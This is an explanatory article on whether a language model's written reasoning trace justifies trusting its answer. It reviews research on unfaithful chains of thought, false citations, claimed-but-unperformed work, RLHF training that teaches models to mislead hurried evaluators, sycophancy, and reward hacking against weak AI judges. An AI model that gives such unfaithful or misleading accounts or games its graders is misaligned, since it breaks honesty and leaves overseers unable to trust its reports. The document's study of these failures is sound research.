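# Whether a Model's Traceable Reasoning Justifies Trust in Its Conclusions

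## What is a model's visible reasoning?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each time computing a likely continuation of what is already there. When asked a hard question, most current models write out some reasoning before the answer, from three lines to dozens of pages. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought, or a trace. It resembles the working that a student shows in an exam, and people tend to read it the same way, assuming that if the working makes sense, the answer is probably right. How far that inference holds depends on how the model produces the text and on what a reader can check in it.

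### From a way of asking to a kind of model

Having models write out their reasoning began as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight examples with written-out steps before a maths problem and let the model continue in the same way. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. When they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a standard set of word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models. It did not help small models, which produced fluent but illogical chains. Later that year, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima (2022) showed that adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised scores without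 any worked examples.

Wei and colleagues tested two simple explanations for why written steps might help. If the benefit came only from extra computation, a row of dots should work as well as sentences, but the dots did about as well as no steps at all. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, however, describes later work at New York University in which strings of dots did stand in for readable steps. If the steps only helped the model access relevant knowledge, they should also help when they come after the answer, but they did not. The order matters because a model computes each new word from the words before it, so only steps that precede the answer can shape it.

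Until 2024, users generally had to ask a model to write out its reasoning steps. That September, OpenAI announced o1, the first of what are now called reasoning models, which write a long trace without being asked. On the 2024 exams of AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

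### What the training rewards

OpenAI credited the improvement to reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts problems many times and the training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on how its attempts are scored. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero. The training rewarded the model for giving a final answer that passed an automatic check and for placing its trace between the right tags. DeepSeek deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning itself, hypothesizing that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model.

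The arithmetic is simple enough to follow. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. If r is the reward of one attempt, the training computes that attempt's "advantage" A:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Roughly speaking, it then raises the probability of every attempt with a positive advantage, including the reasoning steps, and lowers that of the others. For example, the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm is 30 cm. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at this easy question end in 30 and score 1 for accuracy, the other 12 score 0, and all 16 use the tags correctly. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If one of the four reached 30 through two mistakes that cancelled out, it gets the same 1.7 as a flawless solution, because the scores depend only on the final answer and the tags.

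This works very well for getting right answers. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its traces grew steadily longer, though nobody had asked for length. The traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

A model's steps can be mostly sound. When Wei and colleagues checked 50 right answers that Google's LaMDA model had given to GSM8K problems, they found correct reasoning behind 48 of them and coincidence behind the other two. But a model can have a low rate of wrong answers without having a low rate of wrong steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) drew that distinction early. It found that feedback on outcomes is an easy way to get answers right, while getting the trace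 right takes feedback on the steps, or something that approximates it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) later made a similar point, that a model can reach the correct answer through "flawed logic or fortunate errors", and that models trained on final answers still frequently write invalid proofs. To address this, the DeepSeek researchers had a second model grade whole proofs and used the grade as the reward.

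Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used outcome rewards to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured how its traces changed. They tested a trace's influence on the answer by cutting the trace off at successive points, forcing an answer, and recording how far the answer's probability moved. They tested its sufficiency for an outsider by deleting the answer from the trace, giving the rest to another model with and without the question, and comparing the two replies. Training generally improved accuracy, but the trace's influence fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both increased reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points.

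Those counts come from a three-billion-parameter model solving puzzles, many of which it could learn to solve without writing any steps. They should not be applied to the very different systems people consult at work. The defect can also be fixed, since the traces improved and accuracy held when Yu and colleagues added a reward for the two qualities. But developers have to add that reward, because rewarding only the answer does not constrain the steps.

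### Trace, summary, explanation

Readers who look at a model's reasoning often see a different text from the one the model wrote while working toward its answer.

That original text is the raw trace. Some providers return it. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, a page for developers, describes a field that contains the chain of thought and is returned with the answer. The leading American laboratories show at most a summary. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the visible text is never the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and Anthropic's newest models return none unless the developer asks for it. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes similar "thought summaries", as does OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which gives the length of the raw trace as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words).

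When OpenAI announced o1, it explained why it would not show users the model's raw reasoning traces. It wanted to be able to monitor the traces, for instance for signs that a model was manipulating the user. It argued that this would work only if it did not train the traces to comply with its policies or to please readers, and it did not want to show the public such unpolished text. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

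A summary of a model's reasoning may preserve the main ideas, as Anthropic says its summaries do, and still leave out the one step a careful reader would have questioned. Some summaries also contain little to check. OpenAI's documentation gives a sample summary for a question about the capital of France, and it contains only a remark that Paris is well known and some plans for wording the reply.

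It is easy, even for experts, to call a summary of a model's reasoning its chain of thought. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine, "We have released the chain of thought." Quanta noted that the company had released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

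A post-hoc explanation is an account that a model writes once it already has an answer. The obvious case is the reply to a user who asks "why?" afterwards, but the steps in an ordinary reply can be post-hoc too. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summarised trace reaches 21 after three divisions, and the reply then explains Euclid's algorithm. The explanation may be good mathematics, but it did not produce the answer.

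Even a raw trace may not contain all of a model's reasoning. Semafor's *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026), relaying a report by the outlet Transformer, describes a model that can do more of its reasoning "off the scratchpad", without writing it down.

### One triangle, four solutions

"Good reasoning" can mean several things, whichever text a reader has, and the triangle example is enough to distinguish them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show two ways a trace can misrepresent how a model got its answer. A misread number is another kind of failure.

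| Solution | What the model writes | Premises true? | Steps valid? | Answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The legs are 5 and 12. 25 + 144 = 169, and the square root of 169 is 13. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misread length | The legs are 9 and 12. 81 + 144 = 225, and the square root of 225 is 15. The perimeter is 9 + 12 + 15 = 36. | No | Yes | No |
| Silent replacement | The legs are 5 and 12. 25 + 144 = 169, and the square root of 169 is 16. Adding the hypotenuse of 13, the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. | Yes | No | Yes |
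| Copied answer | The legs are 5 and 12. 25 + 144 = 169, and the square root of 169 is 13. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. | Yes | No | No |

A solution is correct if its final answer is right, which here means a perimeter of 30 cm. It is valid if each step follows from the premises and the earlier steps, and sound if the premises are also true. A sound argument always reaches a true conclusion, but a valid argument with a false premise may not. In the solution with the misread length, every line follows from the one before, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. To find the mistake, the reader has to go back to the question and see that the model wrote 9 instead of 5. A false premise can also lead to a correct answer. A model that misread the legs as 7.5 and 10 would validly compute a hypotenuse of 12.5 and, by luck, a perimeter of 30.

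In the silent replacement, the model writes 16 and then uses 13. Following the written steps literally would give 5 + 12 + 16 = 33, so the 13 must have come from something not on the page. Barez and colleagues cite earlier studies that documented real cases of this. The model would still get full marks from a grader who looked only at the final answer, and full reward under DeepSeek's method.

The copied answer has a cause outside the steps. Barez and colleagues imagine that the prompt contained a false hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and that the model took over the 32 without mentioning it. What such a trace lacks is faithfulness: it does not describe what actually led the model to its answer. Barez and colleagues do not ask a faithful explanation to list every internal operation, but it has to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate. The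 silent replacement fails that test as well. The misread length may pass it. If the model really did take 5 for 9 and then calculate as written, the text is an accurate record of a mistake. (Barez and colleagues also speak of "soundness", more loosely than logicians do, for reasoning that meets the appropriate standards. They do not strictly require it of a faithful trace, since a model can really have reasoned badly.)

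Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a reader. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines a plausible explanation as one that is coherent with human reasoning and understanding, and argues that language models are good at producing such explanations whether or not they reflect how the model reached its output. Some researchers also rely on how convincing a trace looks. Barez and colleagues had a model classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and by that estimate 217 of them base central claims on the assumption that the trace is a true account of the model's computation.

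The false sum reveals that the model copied its answer. If the hint contained the right total, 30, and the model copied that, its text could match the clean solution word for word. The reasoning would be sound, correct and plausible, but unfaithful. Readers could not tell the two apart from the text alone, so researchers who study faithfulness deliberately plant hints and watch what changes.

Any reader can see whether a model's reasoning is plausible. Checking whether it is valid takes work, and a summary may have left out the steps that need checking. Checking the premises means looking at the question or at the world. Whether the reasoning is faithful depends on a computation that the reader never sees. Readers want to know whether the answer is correct, but they usually can't look that up, or they would have had little reason to ask the model. Which of these properties can a reader observe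 in a given case, and what do they show about whether the answer is correct?

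## How can a coherent explanation end in a wrong answer?

The sentences in a coherent trace fit together, but the argument can still go wrong in several places. These errors are easiest to find in mathematics, because an expert can point to the exact line where a proof fails. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had eleven reasoning models attempt each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times. Graders with olympiad experience scored the proofs and recorded the first mistake in each one. Most of the mathematical examples below come from their notes.

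### Where an argument breaks

The simplest failure is a false premise followed by valid steps, as with the misread side of the triangle. One of the olympiad problems amounts to raising each number in a row of Pascal's triangle to the power k, averaging the results, and finding which k make the average a whole number in every row. DeepSeek-R1 tested k = 4 on the row 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7, 1. It gave the sum of the fourth powers as 1,894,391, divided by 8 to get 236,798.875, and concluded that k = 4 fails. The division is right, and the conclusion follows from it. But the true sum is 3,395,016, which is divisible by 8, and the answer to the problem is every even k. A reader could have caught the mistake without redoing the sum, because each number in that row appears twice, so the total must be even.

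A model can also rely on a premise without stating it. In another problem, OpenAI's o3-mini had to prove that a point C is the midpoint of a chord of a circle. It reasoned as if C lay outside the circle but never wrote that assumption down. The assumption was false because the midpoint of a chord is always inside the circle.

Other premises come with false citations. On a problem about people sharing a circle of cupcakes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a "Fair Partition Lemma" and credited it to several sources, including a paper with an emoji in its title that Petrov and colleagues believe does not exist. The lemma is almost exactly what the model was asked to prove, so anyone who accepted it had little left to check. It also omits the problem's condition that the groups consist of neighbouring cupcakes, and without that condition it is false.

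An argument can also skip a step that its conclusion depends on. Suppose a model solves x² = 3x by saying that dividing both sides by x trivially gives x = 3. This misses the solution x = 0, because dividing by x works only if x is not 0. Petrov and colleagues found that o3-mini, one of the stronger reasoning models of its day, often skipped crucial steps in its proofs by calling them trivial. When a competent mathematician calls a step trivial, the reader can usually fill it in within a minute, but the steps o3-mini skipped sometimes needed proofs of their own.

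A few confirming cases can be mistaken for a general proof. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Google's Flash-Thinking made a similar mistake when it had to prove a statement about every polynomial of a certain type. It worked through only the polynomial with the roots 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, then treated the statement as proved for all the others. Extending a pattern can be a good way to find a numerical answer, but it doesn't prove that the pattern always holds.

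Sometimes a model reasons well but answers an easier question than the one asked. On the Pascal's triangle problem, Alibaba's model QwQ correctly found that all even k work. It then wrote that the problem required a boxed answer, that the smallest solution is typically expected, and that the answer was therefore 2. Petrov and colleagues blame training in which a program extracts a single boxed answer. Outside mathematics, this kind of substitution can be harder to spot. A model asked whether a drug helps patients live longer may instead accurately explain how much it lowers their cholesterol.

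In spring 2025, failures like these were typical on problems of this difficulty. The best model averaged 12.6 of 42 points, and seven of the eleven models scored 2 or fewer. Faulty logic was the most common first mistake. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have solved it.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports that thirteen judges evaluated 5,062 proofs by six models, mostly for high-school competition problems, and found 43% correct. In more than 1,700 incorrect solutions that the researchers analysed, the models admitted failure only 114 times, and all but five of those admissions came from OpenAI's o3. The error in a wrong proof could be very small. In one DeepSeek-R1 proof that otherwise reads smoothly, a quantity T is at least 3, so 3 − T/3 is at most 2, but the model wrote "at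 least 2".

These error rates describe models from early to mid-2025 and shouldn't be applied to current ones, because AI mathematics has advanced greatly since then. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Lean community certified it the next day. At about the same time, a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared, written by a human, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. The kinds of error found in the 2025 models are still relevant, because any argument can fail in these ways, whether a person or a model produced it.

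### Small errors that add up

Even a model that rarely makes a mistake can be unreliable over a long argument. Suppose that each step has the same chance p of being right, whatever happens in the other steps. The chance that the first two are both right is p × p, the chance for three is p × p × p, and so on:

P(all n steps right) = pⁿ

With 50 steps and a 99% chance for each, this gives 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

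| Chance that a single step is right | All of 10 steps right | All of 50 steps right | All of 200 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

Spot checks are a weak protection here. If one step in 50 is wrong, a reader who picks five steps at random and checks them perfectly will miss it nine times out of ten. (An answer can survive a wrong step, so pⁿ is the chance of a flawless chain and not quite the chance of a right answer.)

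Real errors are not independent, because a model may make many mistakes in a trace when it has misunderstood the problem and none when it has understood it. Suppose the average accuracy per step stays at 99%, but in half of all traces every step is certain to be right and in the other half each step has a 98% chance of being right. The share of flawless 50-step traces is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 68%. With the same average, that share could be anywhere from 50%, if no trace contains more than one error, to 99%, if in each trace either every step is right or every step is wrong.

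Clustering therefore helps, but it also makes errors harder to expose by asking the model again. Petrov and colleagues saw models take the same wrong approach in all their attempts at a problem. On a question about a two-player game, for instance, most models argued that the second player wins, when the first does. Agreement between such attempts is weak evidence that they are right.

A model can also repair its mistakes. If each step has a chance p of being right and the model repairs a share c of its wrong steps, the chance that a step ends up wrong falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). With p at 99% and c at 80%, a 50-step chain ends up with no wrong steps about 90% of the time, compared with 60% without repair. But a model may also change right steps to wrong ones. If it does this to one right step in 200, the 90% drops to about 71%.

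How large c is in practice depends on whether a model can recognise its own mistakes, and the evidence from 2025 is not encouraging. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge finished proofs, and three were less accurate on their own proofs than on the other models'. OpenAI's o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of the others'. These results suggest that a model may be worst at noticing the mistakes it is most likely to make, but they don't measure c directly, because judging a finished proof is a different task from revising a half-written trace.

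### Opposite questions, same answer

The Ajay River is in India, and the Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked separately whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no, although the correct answer is yes. It wrote that the two places are on different continents and too far apart for "south of" to mean much. Someone who saw only the second reply might find it a little pedantic, but would have no obvious reason to suspect that the model could settle the question by comparing hemispheres.

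Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for this pattern systematically. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", on topics such as film release dates, book lengths and geographical locations. They filtered out pairs where the same answer to both questions could be defensible. Fifteen models from six developers then answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step, with nothing in the prompt to bias their answers.

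To separate a systematic pattern from ordinary slips, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if at least 15 of its 20 responses gave the same answer and the model also leaned towards that answer across the whole group of similar questions. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini showed the pattern in 13.5% of pairs, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 in 7.4%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs in all, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs remained ambiguous after filtering, so differences of a fraction of a percent are too small to rank the best models by.

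If X is bigger than Y, the answer to "Is X bigger than Y?" is yes and the answer to "Is Y bigger than X?" is no. A model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong once. When it argues coherently for both answers, one of those arguments has a false conclusion, and a reader can know this without knowing anything about X or Y. Coherence therefore cannot guarantee truth, whatever the rates. It may still make truth more likely, but that depends on frequencies these question pairs were not designed to measure.

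When the models argued both ways, they most often changed the facts they cited, for example by giving the same film different release dates in the two conversations. In other cases they changed the standard of argument, as with the river and the salt flat. For the typical model, in 18% of the flagged pairs the argument changed while the cited facts stayed the same.

Arcuschin and colleagues think that the models often lean towards yes or no for a given type of question and then produce reasons to match. They concede a more innocent explanation, that different wording might lead a model to recall different facts. Two observations count against this. The facts tended to be correct in one version of a question and wrong in the reversed version, with the errors supporting the model's answer. The researchers could also partly predict the lean from the model's internal state before it had written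 any reasoning. The second finding seems stronger, though the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

A higher token limit for reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the pattern slightly more often with a limit of 64,000 tokens than with a limit of 1,024. The share of questions on which it said at least once that it lacked the information to answer fell from 27% with the lower limit to 6.5% with the higher one. In some of the remaining cases with the higher limit, it invented reasons for a yes or a no.

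The same researchers also tested models on 215 problems from the Putnam, a hard undergraduate mathematics competition. One problem is to find every positive whole number n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The only answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its thinking mode, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n of 2 or more, but the trace contains no such examination.

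Arcuschin and colleagues call this an illogical shortcut. They looked for shortcuts only in solutions with the right final answer, to avoid counting ordinary failures. They compared two models from each of three developers, one that writes a long trace and one that does not, and in each pair the model with the long trace took fewer shortcuts. The stronger models could often recognise the flaw. When shown the same step in a new conversation, Claude classed it as invalid. A reader can't rely on the sentence about a careful examination, because it would have looked the same if some larger n had worked.

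### Training on human approval

Training can also make wrong answers more convincing. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's judgments, predicts how they would rate an answer, and that prediction is the reward. This would reliably reward correct answers only if raters always recognised them. Raters in a hurry also go by how an answer looks, so training on their ratings favours answers that persuade them, including wrong ones.

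Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics for one such quality, agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

(old probability) × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's predicted rating and β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose a model at first agrees with the user half of the time, agreeing answers rate 0.5 higher than correcting ones, and β is 2. The odds of agreement are then multiplied by e, about 2.7, and the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 73%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the share would rise to just under 3%. The danger is thus greatest where the model was undecided to begin with. Shapira and colleagues found rating gaps in favour of agreement to be common in their experiments.

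The best-known experiment with human readers, now mainly of historical interest, is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). They trained a small model, Llama 2, to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes and access to the story. RLHF hardly changed how often the model was right, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment and from 47% to 70% in another. In a programming task with ten minutes per program, it rose from 30% to 48%. Before the training, the model might begin its case for a wrong answer by defending option A and end by defending option B. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more persuasive.

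*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems in the original study's code. The training program cut stories off after 482 tokens, though they averaged about 5,000. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted the ratings received none of the story. Training under those conditions can teach a model to sound convincing but can hardly teach it to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing text and used a newer model, Llama 3.1, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

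Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately limited the information because human evaluators do not see everything either. That may be true of some evaluators, but it does not make the set-up typical of RLHF. Chandna and colleagues, however, retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human readers. The original result is best read as showing that hurried people accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to argue without the facts. It is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model, though Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk.

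Other experiments support that general risk. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased unverified claims, weasel words and other misleading language. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that a model rewarded only for persuading learned effective but misleading tactics, and that the training could also make it worse at detecting fabricated claims.

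The effect can also occur when the judge is an AI. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. As training went on, the judge accepted more solutions while fewer of them were right. They then added a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided. With the critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at about 75% instead of 73%, and stayed near its peak for much longer.

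## How well does good reasoning on the page predict a right answer?

In *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2000), the philosopher Peter Lipton says the "best" explanation can mean either the likeliest one, which is most probably correct, or the loveliest one, which would give the most understanding if it were correct. Someone who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely right but has explained almost nothing. A good conspiracy theory ties everything together but is false.

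Lipton thinks that scientists judge how likely a hypothesis is by its "loveliness", meaning how much understanding it would provide if it were true. They favour hypotheses that cover more kinds of phenomena, make more precise claims, supply a mechanism or simplify our view of the world. He is less sure why this should work, and asks why anyone should suppose that "ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds". People who trust a model's answer because its reasoning trace is coherent are making the same kind of inference. They have less to support it, because the model wrote both the answer and the reasons for it, whereas a scientific hypothesis has to fit observations that its author did not make up.

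One of Lipton's own examples suggests how to test the inference. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why women in his hospital were dying of childbed fever. Almost all of them were in one of its two maternity wards, so conditions common to both wards could not explain the difference. Medical students came to the ward with more deaths straight from performing autopsies, but not to the other. Coherence can be tested the same way. If wrong answers come with coherent explanations about as often as right ones do, we cannot use coherence to tell them apart, however much understanding the explanations seem to give.

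### Coherence as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that the answer is right with the chance that it is wrong:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of right answers whose explanations look coherent, divided by the share of wrong answers whose explanations do.

Suppose a model gets 70% of questions of some kind right, and its explanations look coherent for 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and 665 of those look coherent, while 300 are wrong and 255 of those look coherent. That leaves 665 right answers among 920 coherent ones, or about 72%. Seeing a coherent explanation therefore raises the probability that an answer is right by about two percentage points.

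Now suppose the reader checks the explanations and catches enough flaws that only 20% of wrong answers pass. The same 665 right answers pass, along with 60 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 4.75, and an answer that passes has about a 92% chance of being right. Only the false acceptance rate has changed, not the model or its explanations, so an explanation's value as evidence depends on the person or program that examines it.

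A failed check can be more informative than a passed one. In the first case, an answer whose explanation does not look coherent is still right 44% of the time, but in the second only 13% of the time. But a reader can be too strict. If the careful reader also became so suspicious that only 60% of right answers passed, an answer that passed would be right about 88% of the time instead of 92%, and the reader would reject 280 of every 700 right answers.

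The model's overall accuracy matters just as much. On harder questions, where the model is right only 30% of the time, the same careful reader ends up with a 67% chance that the answer is right, while the reader who judges the reasoning by its appearance ends up with 32%.

### Right answers with invalid steps

Measuring a real likelihood ratio requires knowing whether the steps are valid in thousands of traces. This is hard to check in ordinary prose, so Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a program that generates artificial school-maths problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs there are in a salt marsh. The problem also mentions walruses,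 which are irrelevant to the answer.

Each of 21 manatees has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea, or 39 organs. iGSM keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 39 becomes 16. Multiplying by the number of manatees gives 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14, the answer.

The generator specifies which quantities each step needs, so a second program can check a trace line by line. This checker tests whether the trace defines every name before using it, whether each step uses the right quantities, whether the arithmetic is correct and whether the last line gives the requested quantity. It does not test whether a step combines its quantities correctly.

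Puduppully and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems needing up to 15 operations, using only valid traces with no superfluous steps. They then tested the main model on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty, including levels harder than any in training. It got 100% right on the familiar mix of problems, but only 58% at 23 operations. Of those right answers at 23 operations, 31.6% (750 of 2,376) came with invalid traces.

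None of those 750 traces contained an arithmetic error. In 384 of them, the program found an error only when it compared the trace with the problem, and nearly all of these had used a wrong quantity somewhere. Usually that quantity happened to have the same value as the right one, or a later multiplication by zero cancelled the mistake. Such luck is common in this set-up, where every quantity has one of only 23 values and always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time. With larger numbers, fewer wrong steps would end in a right answer.

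The 31.6% also answers a different question from the one a reader has. It starts from right answers and asks how many had valid traces, while a reader has the trace and wants to know about the answer. The counts that Puduppully and colleagues publish allow the calculation in that direction too:

| Operations needed | Answers right | Valid traces among right answers | Valid traces among wrong answers | Likelihood ratio of a valid trace | Right answers among valid traces |
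|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 99.5% | 41% | 2.4 | 99.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 92.5% | 19% | 4.8 | 96.0% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 68.4% | 6% | 10.8 | 93.7% |

The 41% is based on only 49 wrong answers. At 20 operations, the checker performs almost exactly like the careful reader in the invented example. On the hardest problems, a valid trace raises the probability of a right answer from 58% to 94%, and an invalid one lowers it to 32%. So valid reasoning predicted right answers well, even on problems the model often got right without it.

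Most of the exceptions seem to come from the gap in the checker. In one, the model had to multiply the number of each animal by its number of bones and add up the products, but it swapped the bone counts for crocodiles and lizards. This kind of error accounts for all 20 wrong answers with valid traces at 15 operations and 124 of the 132 at 20 operations. A complete check would have done better still, because a sound argument cannot have a false conclusion. But the checker had the generator's list of which quantities depend on which, and a reader who checks only the sums has nothing comparable.

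The researchers next damaged the training traces to see how much their content mattered. One model learned from traces that belonged to other problems. Asked about the bones of a shark, it worked out the ingredients of canned peas and canned broth, got 0 each time, and then gave the correct answer, 11. It got 82% of the familiar problems right without ever writing a valid trace, while a model trained to write no trace at all got 88%. Both did well on short problems, which they could apparently solve without writing anything down, but fell to 25% or less on problems with 15 operations.

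Puduppully and colleagues trained another set of models on traces in which they had randomly shuffled the words and symbols of the opening sentences. When about a fifth of the text was shuffled, accuracy matched that of the ordinary model at every level. When somewhat more was shuffled, accuracy at 15 operations was 75%, three times the score without a trace. None of these models' traces passed the checker, but one unreadable sentence is enough to fail. A reader would still have rejected even the most lightly shuffled traces as nonsense, although the answers that came with them were as good as the ordinary model's.

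Tidier traces, the "lovelier" ones in Lipton's terms, were not reliably likelier to reach the right answer either. The ordinary model almost never calculated anything it did not need, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, and it learned to do the same. This model was less accurate than the ordinary one at 15 operations (87% against 99%) but, if anything, more accurate at 23 (69% against 58%). Two runs of the same recipe can differ by ten points at 23 operations, so the second difference may be noise.

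The main limit of this evidence is the model's size. Yu and colleagues' model, also small, has about 24 times as many parameters, and the systems people consult at work have learned from far more than one kind of puzzle. Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their percentages to such systems. The study also did not test whether the traces were faithful. It does show that the link between answers and valid traces can weaken as problems get harder, even in a model that was trained only on valid traces and has no reason to hide anything. The share of right answers that had valid traces varied little across three training runs, from 68% to 71% on the hardest problems.

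### Right answers by shortcut

Much larger models also reach right answers by methods that an examiner would not accept. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this solution hacking, which they define as getting the right answer but replacing an essential step with searching, guessing or recall when the problem was meant to test a derivation. One model was asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck on the tension, wrote that it remembered the answer was a parabola, which was correct, and added two lines of justification.

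The researchers used a panel of AI judges to look for such shortcuts in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The judges flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% to olympiad-level problems and 37.4% to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. These are shares of all solutions, including wrong ones. The two harder groups also include answers from weaker models. With only the strongest current version of each model family, the rates rise less steeply but still sharply, from 2.2% to 16.1% and 26.3%.

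To calibrate the judges, experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions without seeing the judges' verdicts. The panel of judges agreed with the experts 75% of the time. It caught 61% of the shortcuts the experts found, but only 44% in chemistry, where a judge may have to work out the rival compounds to spot a guess. It also flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean. Ren and colleagues treat their shortcut rates as lower bounds, and the estimates rose in every subject when they used the expert labels to correct an earlier version of the detector. But only one expert labelled each solution, and even the experts found some cases borderline, so the trend with difficulty is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

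The concept of a hack needs care, as one case from Ren and colleagues shows. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until one set gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

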